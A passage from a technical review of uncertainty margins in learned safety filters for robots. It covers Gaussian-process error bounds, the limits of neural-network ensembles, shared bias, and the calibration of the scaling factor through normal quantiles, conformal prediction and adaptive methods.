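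For the larger robots of the Safety Gym benchmark, Zhao and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with what they call a deep Gaussian process, citing Gal and Ghahramani's dropout method. They acknowledge that the error bound and the guarantee that depends on it no longer hold. On two tasks, the filtered learner's average safety cost during training was still only 1% and 0.06% of that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a filter, and its reward was 94% and 88% of PPO's. A different filter, which used learned dynamics without a margin for uncertainty, did not reduce the cost. Zhao and colleagues attribute its failure partly to the lack of an error bound for neural networks, but their own dropout model lacks one too. The result supports the margin as a practical tool, but the million training transitions came from an unfiltered PPO learner, so collecting the data was not itself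 safe.

### What the proof needs from a network

The proof uses features z(x) that are fixed before the data arrive. An ordinary neural network learns its features, so there is no fixed function space in which to state B. A designer could freeze every layer except the last and apply the theorem with the last hidden layer's outputs as z(x). The true dynamics would then have to be an exact weighted sum of those outputs, with a known limit on the weights. If the earlier layers learned from the same measurements, the features would also depend on the noise, which the theorem does not allow. Fitting a Gaussian process's length scale to the data causes the same problem. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, call this problem an important open question.

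The proof also depends on the exact posterior. The matrix V appears in both the error and σ, which is why σ can limit the error. In an ensemble, the mean prediction depends on where gradient descent stopped, and the disagreement depends on how five such runs happened to differ. No inequality connects the error of the mean prediction to the disagreement. The guarantee can still hold for approximate Gaussian processes if their mean and variance come with numerical error limits, as in the 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues. Dropout, variational inference and SWAG do not supply such limits for neural networks.

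A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel also ties σ to distance from the data. After one exact measurement at distance r,

σ² = 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²).

σ is 0.10 at a tenth of a length scale from the data, 0.80 at one length scale, and 0.99 at two. Far from all data it returns to 1, where the error bound is at least B. No function with norm B can exceed B in size, so the bound holds there even though the model has learned nothing about that area. Training doesn't force an ensemble's predictions to separate far from the data. On the cart's unrecorded slope their spread may be near zero, and multiplying it by 5.55 leaves it near zero. For networks, bounds that explicitly include the distance to the data can provide the missing growth in uncertainty.

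### Assuming that the model is calibrated

A safety proof uses only the inequality "model error is at most kσ", so theory papers can assume it and call the model calibrated without saying how to obtain one. Zhao and colleagues define a calibrated model as one for which the inequality holds for some k, and they cite theorems that give the value of k for Gaussian processes. CRABS and SBSRL, which use sets of models, instead assume that the set covers the truth.

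For a neural network, the existence of k is a very weak claim. If σ never falls below some small positive number and the errors are finite, the largest ratio of error to σ works as k, but it may be too large to be useful in a filter. At the wall, the five networks predicted a disturbance of −0.03 with a disagreement of 0.0071. If the true value is −0.05, a k of about 2.8 covers the error. If the networks make the same error somewhere else with a disagreement of only 0.0005, k has to be 40 everywhere, and the margin at the wall becomes 28 cm. A single point where the disagreement is far too small for the error therefore makes the margin too large wherever the disagreement was adequate. If the disagreement is zero at a wrong prediction, no k is large enough.

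The word "calibrated" adds to the confusion because forecasters usually use it to mean correct coverage, which is much weaker than the error bound the safety proof assumes. That bound must also hold after each retraining. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem covers every N, but each retraining gives an ensemble a new mean and spread, and the old k may be too small for them.

### How the Gaussian-process bound fails

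A theorem with unverifiable conditions may be little better than an assumption, and the conditions on Gaussian processes are hard to verify. The 2021 experiments of Fiedler and colleagues show what a wrong kernel can do. They generated 50 functions of norm 2 and trained a Gaussian process on each 10,000 times, with 50 new measurements every time. When the kernel was right, k ranged from 4.20 for δ = 0.1 to 4.88 for δ = 0.0001, and the true function stayed inside the band in every repetition. (The formula they printed does not divide R by √λ, which makes k too small when λ is below 1. The formula in the 2024 paper does.)

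Fiedler and colleagues then generated functions with a length scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a length scale of 0.5, which suits smoother functions. For δ = 0.1, two of the 50 functions left the band more than the permitted 10% of the time. For δ = 0.0001, thirteen exceeded the permitted rate. They found no such failures when they generated the functions in the more usual way, by adding kernels together, so a designer who tests a bound only on functions of that kind can easily miss the ones that break it.

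Choosing too short a length scale is safer, because the function space for a short length scale contains the space for a longer one. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that the bound then holds unchanged, but the same function can have a larger norm in the larger space. On the real line, a hump with length scale 0.5 and norm 1 has norm 1.36 when the kernel's length scale is 0.2, so B has to increase. They also prove a version of the bound that tolerates a wrong kernel. This version contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95, although a function of norm 2 stays between −2 and 2.

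B is at least as troublesome as the kernel. Much of the evidence comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying only settings that a Gaussian process predicts are safe. The theoretical k is often too large to permit any exploration, so implementers have set it by hand to 2, 3 or 4. The 2024 study by Fiedler and colleagues tested k = 2 on 100 functions of norm 10. On average, 27% of the bands failed to contain the true function somewhere. Failures were to be expected because the theorem requires k to be at least B, which is 10 here. Away from the data, the band with k = 2 extends only from −2 to 2, but a function of norm 10 can go well beyond it. In another test, SafeOpt with k = 2 tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

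The remedy is to calculate k, which requires B. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that setting B too high makes the algorithm overcautious, while setting it too low can lead the algorithm to explore unsafe settings. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), B is so hard to set in practice that no fixed choice gives a formal guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the need for a known B "a severe limitation" and concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on it.

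Another 2025 paper, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, addresses this by estimating the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proving safety for the resulting algorithm. Any such estimate needs a further assumption, because a narrow spike between the measured points would raise the norm without changing the data. The 2024 study instead bases safety on a Lipschitz constant of the function. Engineers can relate this constant to a physical system more easily than they can a norm, but they still have to know it beforehand.

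Even with the right B, the bound can be very loose. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares it with the tightest bounds obtainable when the noise has a known maximum. In one test, the average distance between the upper and lower limits was 20 for the tightest bounds and 1,090 for the Gaussian-process bound. Doubling B, the assumed norm, increased these distances to 24 and 2,158, so a designer who doubles B to be safe nearly doubles the Gaussian-process margin. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, avoid scaling the posterior deviation, but their global result limits only the expected extreme values of the function. A safety filter could not use it as an error bound because individual functions can exceed the expected value.

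Exact inference is also limited by its computation, which grows with the cube of the number of transitions. In Zhao and colleagues' method, halving the grid spacing for the arm's four-dimensional state would multiply the number of transitions by about 16 and the computation for exact regression by about 4,000. The Gaussian process therefore offers a guarantee mainly for small systems whose designers can justify a kernel and a norm. Its advantage over an ensemble is that these assumptions are explicit and a designer who accepts them can calculate k.

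### Very wide networks

The modified ensemble of He and colleagues offers a way to apply the theorem to neural networks. At infinite width, its members are exact samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel Θ, so the mean and standard deviation of infinitely many members are that posterior's μ and σ. If the true dynamics have a norm of at most B in the function space of Θ, and the noise and λ also meet the theorem's conditions, the same error bound applies to the ensemble.

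The conditions are restrictive. In this limit the weights hardly move during training, so the network can't learn better features than it started with, and learning features is a main reason for using a network. B becomes a norm in the space of Θ, a kernel that comes from the architecture and has no direct connection with friction or slopes. Calculating k from the data requires the determinant of an N × N matrix, so computing time again grows as N³ unless the designer uses an approximation, and k must then also allow for the approximation's error.

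Real ensembles also have a finite number of members, each of finite width. An error bound for finite-width networks has to add the largest difference, anywhere in the region, between their predictions and those of the infinite-width limit. Having few members adds another error, even if each one is a perfect posterior sample. With five samples from a normal distribution, the calculated standard deviation has a 1% chance of being less than 0.27 times the true one. To guard against that at a single state, the designer would have to multiply k by 3.7, and covering a whole region would require a larger factor.

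## How violations arise when the models agree and are wrong

Training more networks makes the estimated spread more precise, but it does not reveal an error that all the networks make. A safety filter can therefore subtract exactly the margin its formula gives and still let the system leave the safe set.

### The part of the error that cancels

For one state and action, let d be the true expected value of the quantity that the networks predict. Member m predicts

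d̂ₘ = d + b + εₘ.

Here b is the shared bias, the average error of all the networks that the same training procedure could produce from the same data. The individual deviation εₘ comes from the randomness of training and averages to zero over many networks. The ensemble's mean prediction is d + b + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of the M deviations. Subtracting this mean from each prediction removes both d and b, so the squared spread is

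s² = Σ (εₘ − ε̄)² / (M − 1).

The expected squared error of the mean prediction is b² + v/M, where v is the variance of the deviations. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the mean converges to d + b instead of d. The spread converges to √v, which can be small however large b is.

At the wall, the five networks predicted disturbances of −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.03 and −0.04. If the true disturbance is −0.08, the networks share a bias of about 0.05. Their deviations from their mean are 0.01, 0, 0, 0 and −0.01. Using a hundred such networks instead of five would reduce the typical error of the mean from 5.01 cm to 5.00 cm.

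Some error that looks like bad luck in the data also belongs to b. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate the variation between training runs on one dataset from the variation between datasets, and point out that many methods capture only the first. If the only measurement of the drift at one spot is 2 cm off, all five networks fit the same wrong number. Bootstrapping exposes some of this error.

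If the prior suits the system, the variance of an exact Bayesian posterior equals the expected squared error over the systems that the prior and the data allow, so it includes the bias. Trained ensembles and approximate posteriors don't have this property. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no estimate computed from a distribution over models can be complete, since measuring the bias requires knowing the truth, but this is too sweeping for an exact posterior with a suitable prior.

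### From a missed condition to a collision

With k = 2, the filter at the wall commanded a displacement of −0.0559. The robot's next position is 0.5 − 0.0559 − 0.08 = 0.364, but the barrier condition required 0.4. The shortfall of 0.0359 is the uncovered error r, the part of the 0.05 prediction error that exceeds the margin of 0.0141. To cover the whole error, k would have to be about 7.1. The worst-member rule permits a displacement of −0.06, which leaves the robot slightly further short, at 0.36.

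The robot is still 36 cm from the wall. But suppose the policy keeps pushing forward and the same error recurs. Each step then changes x to 0.8x − 0.0359, which gives the positions

0.500, 0.364, 0.255, 0.169, 0.099, 0.043, −0.001.

The robot crosses the wall at the sixth step, although the filter's own inequality held at all six.

In general, if the uncovered error is never more than r, then h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(xₜ) − r. Applying this t times produces a geometric series:

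h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(x₀) − r (1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹)

= (1 − α)ᵗ (h(x₀) + r/α) − r/α.

The first term shrinks to zero, so h can fall as low as −r/α in the limit. For the robot, this is 18 cm beyond the wall if nothing stops it. Setting the last line to zero gives the time at which h can first become negative:

t = ln(1 + α h(x₀)/r) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

The result is 5.97 steps. Halving r to 0.018 delays the crossing only to the ninth step. A smaller α makes the filter more cautious at each step but also weakens the pull back towards the safe set. With α = 0.05, the robot crosses at the eleventh step, but the limit is 72 cm beyond the wall.

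A single breach of the condition cannot take the system out of the safe set if h is at least r/(1 − α) before the breach. At the wall, this threshold is 4.5 cm. Breaches are therefore dangerous when they happen close to the edge of the safe set or when they repeat.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the same limit for random disturbances whose largest effect on h is known. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) shows that, in continuous time, a bounded disturbance leaves a slightly larger set invariant. If dh/dt ≥ −λh − r, that set is h ≥ −r/λ. Proposition 3 of Kaypak and colleagues has the same form, with their assumed error limits in place of a measured r. All these results require the filter to also have a permitted action when the state is outside the original safe set. A designer can use them only after finding an upper limit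 on r.

### Missing inputs and poor fits

A variable missing from the state can produce the error at the wall. Suppose half the records there come from a dry floor, where the disturbance is 0.02, and half from a wet floor, where it is −0.08, and no sensor distinguishes the two. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, −0.03. With enough records, every network's prediction approaches that value and the disagreement approaches zero, but on a wet floor every prediction is still 5 cm too optimistic. Ataei and Dhiman saw variance shrink like this in well-sampled regions.

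Networks that also output a variance do better in this case. Their inputs do not distinguish the two floors, so the difference between the floors looks like noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the predicted noise rises to that size. A margin of two total standard deviations would be about 0.10, twice what the wet floor requires.

Jiménez and colleagues show a similar effect when the networks have all the inputs but fit them badly. They trained a deep ensemble on noisy samples of sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), which oscillates rapidly for small x and then flattens out. Where the curve oscillates, regularisation (a penalty on complicated functions) kept the networks from following it. The predicted noise rose there, although the true noise was close to zero, and the networks' disagreement stayed low. The higher predicted noise helps a margin that includes the noise term, but only against errors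 that appear in the training data. If every record came from a dry floor, the predicted noise would not account for errors on the wet one.

Researchers often treat agreement between models as a sign of accuracy, "assuming sufficient representational capacity", as *Biased Dreams* (2026) puts it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) assume that bias is negligible wherever their ensemble is certain enough. More capacity does not solve the problem of the two floors, because a network of any size would still predict the average.

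### Extrapolation and abrupt changes

Outside the range of the training data, networks can agree because of their architecture. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative inputs with zero and pass positive ones unchanged. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it eventually follows a straight line in any direction. Suppose a car in a bend drifts outward by 1 cm per step at 1 m/s, and the drift grows with the square of the speed. Networks trained on speeds up to 1 m/s learn roughly the same slope at the end of the data, 2 cm for each additional m/s. If they all continue along it, they predict a drift of 3 cm at 2 m/s, where the true drift is 4 cm. Their small disagreement reflects only how precisely they learned the slope, so it doesn't reveal the error from extending that slope in a straight line.

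Abrupt changes cause shared errors even within the range of the data. Contact is a common example, because the force on a robot's foot is zero until the foot touches the ground. Suppose the disturbance at the wall jumps from −0.01 to −0.09 where carpet meets ice. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between the nearest records on the two sides it predicts −0.05, which is wrong by 4 cm whichever surface the robot is on. The members may place the change at different points in the gap, and their disagreement would give some warning. But their shared training procedure may bias them all toward the same smooth transition. Closer records narrow the affected strip, but collecting them means driving repeatedly onto the ice.

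### Gaps between clusters of data

Two common approximate posteriors can understate uncertainty between clusters of data. Suppose a cart has records only at speeds near −1 and +1 m/s. Its wheels might stick at low speed, which none of the records would show, so the predicted spread should be large in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot produce such a spread if it uses dropout on its hidden units or independent normal distributions for its weights.

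The proof for dropout is short. The network's output is Σ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)) + c, where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, a linear function of x plus a constant, and ψ(a) is the larger of a and 0. Dropout leaves the first layer fixed and makes the output weights wᵢ independent, so the variances add up:

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ(x))² + Var(c).

Each ψ(aᵢ(x))² is convex, and so is their weighted sum. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.5 cm at −1 and +1 m/s, it is therefore at most 0.5 cm at every speed in between.

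With independent normal weights, the first layer is random too and the bound is a little weaker. If the line between two points passes through the origin, the variance at any point on the line that is closer to the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. For the cart, the standard deviation in the gap is at most 0.71 cm. Changing the prior or the training algorithm does not change either bound, because the theorems cover every distribution in the two families.

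The cause is the missing correlation between weights. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with two hidden units and two data points. For the curve to vary between the points and still pass through both, its kinks must move, and several weights must change together to keep the curve fixed at the points. Weights that vary independently also move the curve at the data points, so they can vary only slightly if the curve is to fit well.

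Exact inference does not have this weakness. On a test with two clusters in a plane, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide limit gave almost identical results, both with a markedly larger spread in the gap between the clusters. The theorems also do not extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both families can approximate any continuous mean together with any continuous variance.

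But training did not find those solutions. Between the clusters, the standard deviations from both methods were often about a tenth of those in the infinite-width limit, and adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from a distribution with a suitably wide spread between the clusters, further training removed that spread, so the underestimate is due at least partly to the training objective.

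This weakness also affects which data a learner collects. Foong and colleagues started each method with five records from a dataset with 14 input variables and let it request 50 more, each time the one with the largest predicted variance. The single-layer network with independent weights reached a test error of 0.94, close to the error of about 1 from always predicting the average. Choosing records at random gave 0.15. The network requested no records from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre. With the infinitely wide limit, choosing by variance reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.04. A robot that explores where its predicted spread is largest could likewise leave a gap unexplored while its filter applies only a small margin there.

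The theorems do not cover deep ensembles, whose members can bend differently in a gap.

### A measured case: a four-legged robot

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) measured how far an ensemble's spread falls short of its errors. The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, and its successor, RWM-U, uses disagreement among five predictors to penalise uncertain predictions. Singh tested the published model on ten 20-second episodes of walking and compared it with rebuilt versions and five separately trained networks.

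The table gives the ratio of the mean squared error after one step to the value the spread implies, which should be 1. The other columns give the factor k for which 68% of the errors would lie within k times the disagreement. In a normal distribution, 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

| Ensemble | Squared error ratio, one step | k, one step | k, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
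| Published model | 174 | 6.6 | 31 |
| Rebuilt model | 7.6 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Five separate networks | 2.6 | not measured | not measured |

Even at one step, every ensemble's errors were larger than its spread implied. For the published model, a margin of two correct standard deviations would be about 13 times the models' disagreement. Even that might be too small, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. After Singh rescaled the spread to fit the errors at 100 steps, two standard deviations covered only 84% of them, compared with the 95% expected from a normal distribution.

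For models with known training data, the ratio of error to spread at one step was about the same on training episodes as on withheld episodes, so unfamiliar states do not explain the shortfall in spread. The shortfall may arise partly because each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Separately trained networks reduced the ratio at 100 steps by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.0, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and a comparison at equal size could not show whether separate training itself helped.

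RWM-U's predicted noise did not cover its error either, although predicted noise would have covered the error on the wet floor. RWM-U's loss is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution, not the Gaussian likelihood. The expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 whatever the error in μ. In the published model, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step error.

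The published evaluation code also gave every predictor the action from the previous time step instead of the current one, which increased the one-step error by 55%. An unmodelled delay between a filter's command and the motor would have a similar effect.

The factors in the table cannot be applied to other systems, because the data cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the last two rows rest on only four stretches of walking. The errors also include any randomness in the recorded motion, which disagreement between the models is not meant to cover. Singh does not separate the moments of foot contact from the rest of the motion, and no filter used the margins.

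The disagreement ranked errors much better than it measured their size. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

### New policies and chosen actions

Disagreement between models may rank prediction errors well on recorded data but poorly after the policy changes. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict compressed features of future observations. Their disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with prediction error on data from a policy that performed the task, but 0.027 when the actions were random. The correlation weakened as the starting situations moved away from the training data, and also as the later actions did. The predicted futures also drifted towards familiar data, while the real ones did not. If a dynamics model behaves this way, a filter that looks several steps ahead evaluates its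 margin at states that are more familiar than those the system will reach.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy searches for the actions with the highest predicted return and can therefore find and exploit the model's blind spots. This matters most when high-reward actions are also dangerous, as when the shortest route runs along the edge of the safe set.

Selection can defeat the margin even if the standard deviation is correct. Suppose the most rewarding actions all breach the barrier condition very slightly, and the model's errors are normal and independent from one action to the next. With k = 2, each of these actions has a 2.3% chance of passing the filter, so a test on randomly chosen actions gives a coverage of 97.7%. The chance that at least one of n candidates passes is

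1 − 0.977ⁿ,

which is 21% for ten candidates and 90% for a hundred. A planner that takes the most rewarding action that passes will then execute one whose error exceeds the margin. On executed actions, coverage is therefore at most 79% with ten candidates and 10% with a hundred.

Errors at neighbouring actions are usually similar, so a hundred candidates may give only a few independent chances of an error. But a planner considers new candidates at every step, and training repeats the search over many policies. Frauenknecht and colleagues think that an earlier ensemble-based filter's frequent violations were likely due to such exploitation of model errors.

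Selection also favors actions whose margins are too small. If twenty actions have the same true spread and each spread is estimated independently from five networks, the smallest estimate is typically less than two-fifths of the true value. The filter applies its smallest margin to that action and is therefore more likely to permit it. For this reason, a coverage test should use actions that the filter and its policy chose, not a random sample of recorded actions.

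### Errors that persist from step to step

The robot reached the wall in six steps because its error had the same sign every time. If the true disturbance were still 5 cm from the prediction, but equally likely to be above or below it, independently at each step, a robot with the same margin would cross by the sixth step only if all six errors went towards the wall. The probability of that is 1/64.

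Cosner and colleagues bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, using the variance of h and the largest amount by which h can fall below its expected value. Their bound requires the expected value of h, given the history so far, to satisfy the barrier condition at every step. Deviations from that expected value then average to zero and partly cancel. A bias that the models share and the margin does not cover lowers the expected value itself, so the theorem does not apply, however small the variance is.

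Model errors usually persist from one step to the next because the system moves only a short distance in each step and conditions such as a wet floor carry over. The misses that 95% coverage allows can therefore come in one long run, which does more harm than the same number of scattered misses.

Planners that simulate several steps can hide this persistence. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes drawing one model for a whole episode, which preserves the dependence between steps, from drawing a new one at every step, which does not. With the five networks at the wall and a fixed sequence of commands, keeping one network for 25 steps gives final positions with a standard deviation of 16 cm. Drawing a new network at every step, as Kaypak and colleagues' planner does, reduces the standard deviation to 3 cm because optimistic and pessimistic predictions cancel.

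RWM-U feeds all five predictors the average of their predictions, so they never follow separate paths. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of the published model's errors were within one standard deviation, instead of the expected 68%. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. Separate paths let the predictors' individual deviations accumulate, but any bias they share also accumulates and still does not appear in the spread.

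## Choosing the scaling factor

Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem gives a formula for k for a Gaussian process, which designers can use if they accept the theorem's conditions. Ensembles and approximate posteriors have no such formula, so designers choose k using an assumed probability distribution, trial runs or recorded prediction errors.

### What k means under different assumptions

Suppose the margin should cover the harmful error, the amount by which h turns out lower than predicted, with probability 95%. If the error is normally distributed with the predicted standard deviation, k is 1.64. If the designer knows nothing about the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality gives √(0.95/0.05), or 4.36. Both values assume that the predicted mean and standard deviation are exactly right.

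Five networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the predictions are normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from M of them has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2(M − 1)), which is 35% for M = 5. In one case in ten, the value calculated from five networks is less than 0.42 times or more than 1.54 times the true value. Reducing the uncertainty to 10% would take 51 networks.

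Student's t-distribution allows for this. If the truth and the five predictions are independent draws from one normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the difference between the truth and the ensemble's mean has 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 times the variance of a single draw. The ratio of this difference to √1.2 times the calculated standard deviation follows a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% point is 2.13. This gives k = 2.13 × √1.2 = 2.34. With twenty networks, k would be 1.77. The calculation treats the truth as one more member of the ensemble, so it does not protect against a bias that all the members share.

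These values apply to one step, but a run has many. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one miss during a run is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps to at most 5%, a designer can allow a risk of 0.005% per step.

| Assumption | k for 5% risk at one step | k for 5% risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, known standard deviation | 1.64 | 3.89 |
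| Normal errors, five exchangeable members | 2.34 | 17.0 |
| Any distribution with known mean and variance | 4.36 | 141 |

For the robot near the wall, whose five networks disagree by 0.0071, k = 141 gives a margin of one metre, but the robot is only half a metre from the wall.

Boole's inequality holds whether or not the errors at different steps are related. If they are independent, its 5% bound is close to the true risk of 4.9%. If the error is instead the same multiple of the predicted deviation at all 1,000 steps, k = 1.64 is enough to keep 95% of runs free of misses. The right value for normally distributed errors is therefore between 1.64 and 3.89, depending on how long errors persist. Even if they persist for the whole run, k = 1.64 is not safe, because the margin is too small at every step in the other 5% of runs.

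The small increase from 1.64 to 3.89 also depends on the errors still being normally distributed far from the mean, at events that happen once in 20,000 steps. A few hundred recorded transitions are too few to confirm this.

### Nominal quantiles and trial runs

The simplest method is to choose a probability and look up the corresponding quantile of the normal distribution. Cheng and colleagues' k = 2 is one such quantile, and so is 2.33, which corresponds to Dhiman and colleagues' 99% probability. This method needs no data beyond the training data, but the probability describes the model's predictive distribution, which may describe its errors poorly. For two-sided 68% coverage, the normal distribution gives a factor of 1, while the factors Singh measured for a four-legged robot ranged from 2.6 to 31.

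Another method is to run the controller in simulation with several values of k and keep the smallest one that causes no violations. This tests the whole system, including the barrier function and the policy, but rare failures take many runs to find. At 95% confidence, 20 runs without a violation only rule out failure rates above 14%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 such runs.

Choosing the best of several settings weakens the evidence still further. If five settings each fail in 10% of runs, each has a 12% chance of completing twenty test runs without a failure. The chance that at least one of them does so is 48% if the tests are independent. The chosen setting therefore needs a fresh set of test runs. The simulator must also include the errors that matter, since runs on a simulated dry floor can't show how large k must be on a wet one.

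Vignola and colleagues adjusted the strictness of their constraint in a similar way. In their Gaussian-process experiments, they fixed the number of sampled models at thirty to match the amount of computation used by ActSafe, an earlier algorithm for safe exploration. They found by experiment that they could tighten the cost limit less than ActSafe does and still satisfy it. Their safety theorem does not cover a value found this way.

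### Recalibration on held-out transitions

Recorded errors measure directly how large k has to be. The designer sets aside some transitions, trains the model on the rest and compares its predictions with what happened in the held-out transitions. For transition i, the useful quantity is the ratio

Rᵢ = (h(x̂ᵢ) − h(xᵢ)) / σᵢ,

where x̂ᵢ is the predicted next state, xᵢ the observed one and σᵢ the predicted standard deviation of h. A margin of kσᵢ covers the error exactly when Rᵢ is at most k. At the wall, a true disturbance of −0.05 instead of the predicted −0.03 gives a ratio of 0.02/0.0071, or 2.8.

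One form of recalibration multiplies every predicted deviation by the root mean square of these ratios and then by the normal quantile. It works badly when a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose 90 of 99 ratios equal 1 and nine equal 6. The root mean square is 2.05, so for nominal 95% coverage k = 1.64 × 2.05, or about 3.4. That covers only 91% of the held-out errors. Singh's rescaled deviations had the same weakness, and a margin of two deviations covered 84% of errors instead of 95%.

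Sorting the ratios avoids any assumption about their distribution. In this example, covering 95% of the held-out errors takes k = 6.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the sorted list into a guarantee about the next transition. With 99 held-out ratios, the designer sets k to the 95th smallest. The next transition will add a hundredth ratio. If all hundred are exchangeable, the new ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with probability 95% its rank is at most 95 and it does not exceed k.

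For n held-out transitions and a permitted risk δ, the rank to choose is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If that rank is larger than n, no finite k gives the guarantee. A 95% guarantee for a single step therefore requires at least 19 transitions. Keeping the total risk at 5% over a run of 1,000 steps requires a risk of 0.005% per step, which takes at least 19,999 transitions.

The argument does not require an accurate model or normally distributed errors. A poor estimate of σ makes the margin too large in some places and too small in others, but the overall coverage is still 95%. The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out transitions. With 99 independent transitions per set, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

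Coverage is also an average over states. Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, note an earlier proof that no finite data set can give exact coverage at every state without further assumptions, unless the predicted region includes everything. Their method, LUCCa, instead divides the space of states and actions into parts and calculates a separate factor for each. A strip of wet floor near the wall could then have its own factor, with a miss rate there of at most 5% on average. However, each part needs at least 19 transitions of its own.

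LUCCa handles several state components together by replacing the ratio with the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂)), where Σ is the predicted covariance. In one dimension, this is the size of the error divided by σ. The predicted region is an ellipsoid, so it can be narrow in directions the model predicts well. Marques and Berenson start from a model whose uncertainty estimate covers only noise and use the calibrated factor to account for errors in the dynamics too.

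The method was tested on a point mass controlled by its acceleration, after large changes in the dynamics. The held-out transitions must come from the environment where the robot will operate, not the one where the model was trained. The basic guarantee covers only the first step of a plan. Extending it to later steps requires the approximate dynamics to be linear and adds conditions on the controller.

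### When the controller changes its own data

Using a newly calculated k in the safety filter can invalidate the calculation, because the robot may reach conditions that the data didn't cover. Suppose engineers collect 99 transitions with k = 5. If the mean prediction is right and the disagreement stays at 0.0071, the robot stays at least 18 cm from the wall. Based on the held-out ratios, k = 2 appears to be enough. But with k = 2 the robot can come within 7 cm of the wall, where it may drive onto a wet strip that none of the 99 transitions included. The ratio measured there is not exchangeable with the held-out ratios, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

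Reinforcement learning breaks exchangeability in other ways too. Each retraining changes the predictions and their spread, and each new policy visits different states. Even with a fixed policy, neighbouring transitions in a run are more alike than distant ones. The optimiser also tends to select actions whose margins are small by chance, which is another reason to calibrate on executed actions.

One remedy is to calibrate, freeze the controller and calibrate again. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a controller that switches from its usual policy to a learned safe policy. The controller decides when to switch using a value function, which estimates how safe the system can remain from a given state. The first calibration uses conformal prediction to correct this function for overestimating safety, after which the switching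 rule stays fixed. The second calibration uses new trajectories from the resulting controller to certify its safety.

The second calibration treats a whole trajectory as one data point, so the steps within it may depend on one another. With a barrier filter, a designer could similarly score each of 99 runs by its largest ratio. With probability 95%, the 95th smallest score would be large enough for every step of a new run, so the designer would not have to divide the risk among steps. But using this value in the filter would change the runs again, so the designer would have to test it on another batch. A learner that retrains after every batch would have to repeat the procedure each time.

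Adaptive conformal methods give up exchangeability and correct the margin during operation. A simple version raises k after a miss and lowers it slightly after every other step:

kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + η (missₜ − 0.05),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Adding this up over T steps gives

share of misses = 0.05 + (k at the end − k at the start) / (ηT).

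If η = 0.1 and k rises from 2 to 3 over 1,000 steps, the margin is too small in 6% of those steps. If the ratios have an upper limit, k does too, so the last term shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The result holds however the data arise, even if the controller's actions change them.

This restores the average rate of misses over a long run, but gives no guarantee for any particular step. On parts of the floor where predictions are accurate, k keeps falling until misses occur again. With η = 0.1, k falls by 1 over 200 steps without a miss, so a robot that has crossed a long stretch of carpet reaches the ice with a smaller margin. Trakas and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments.

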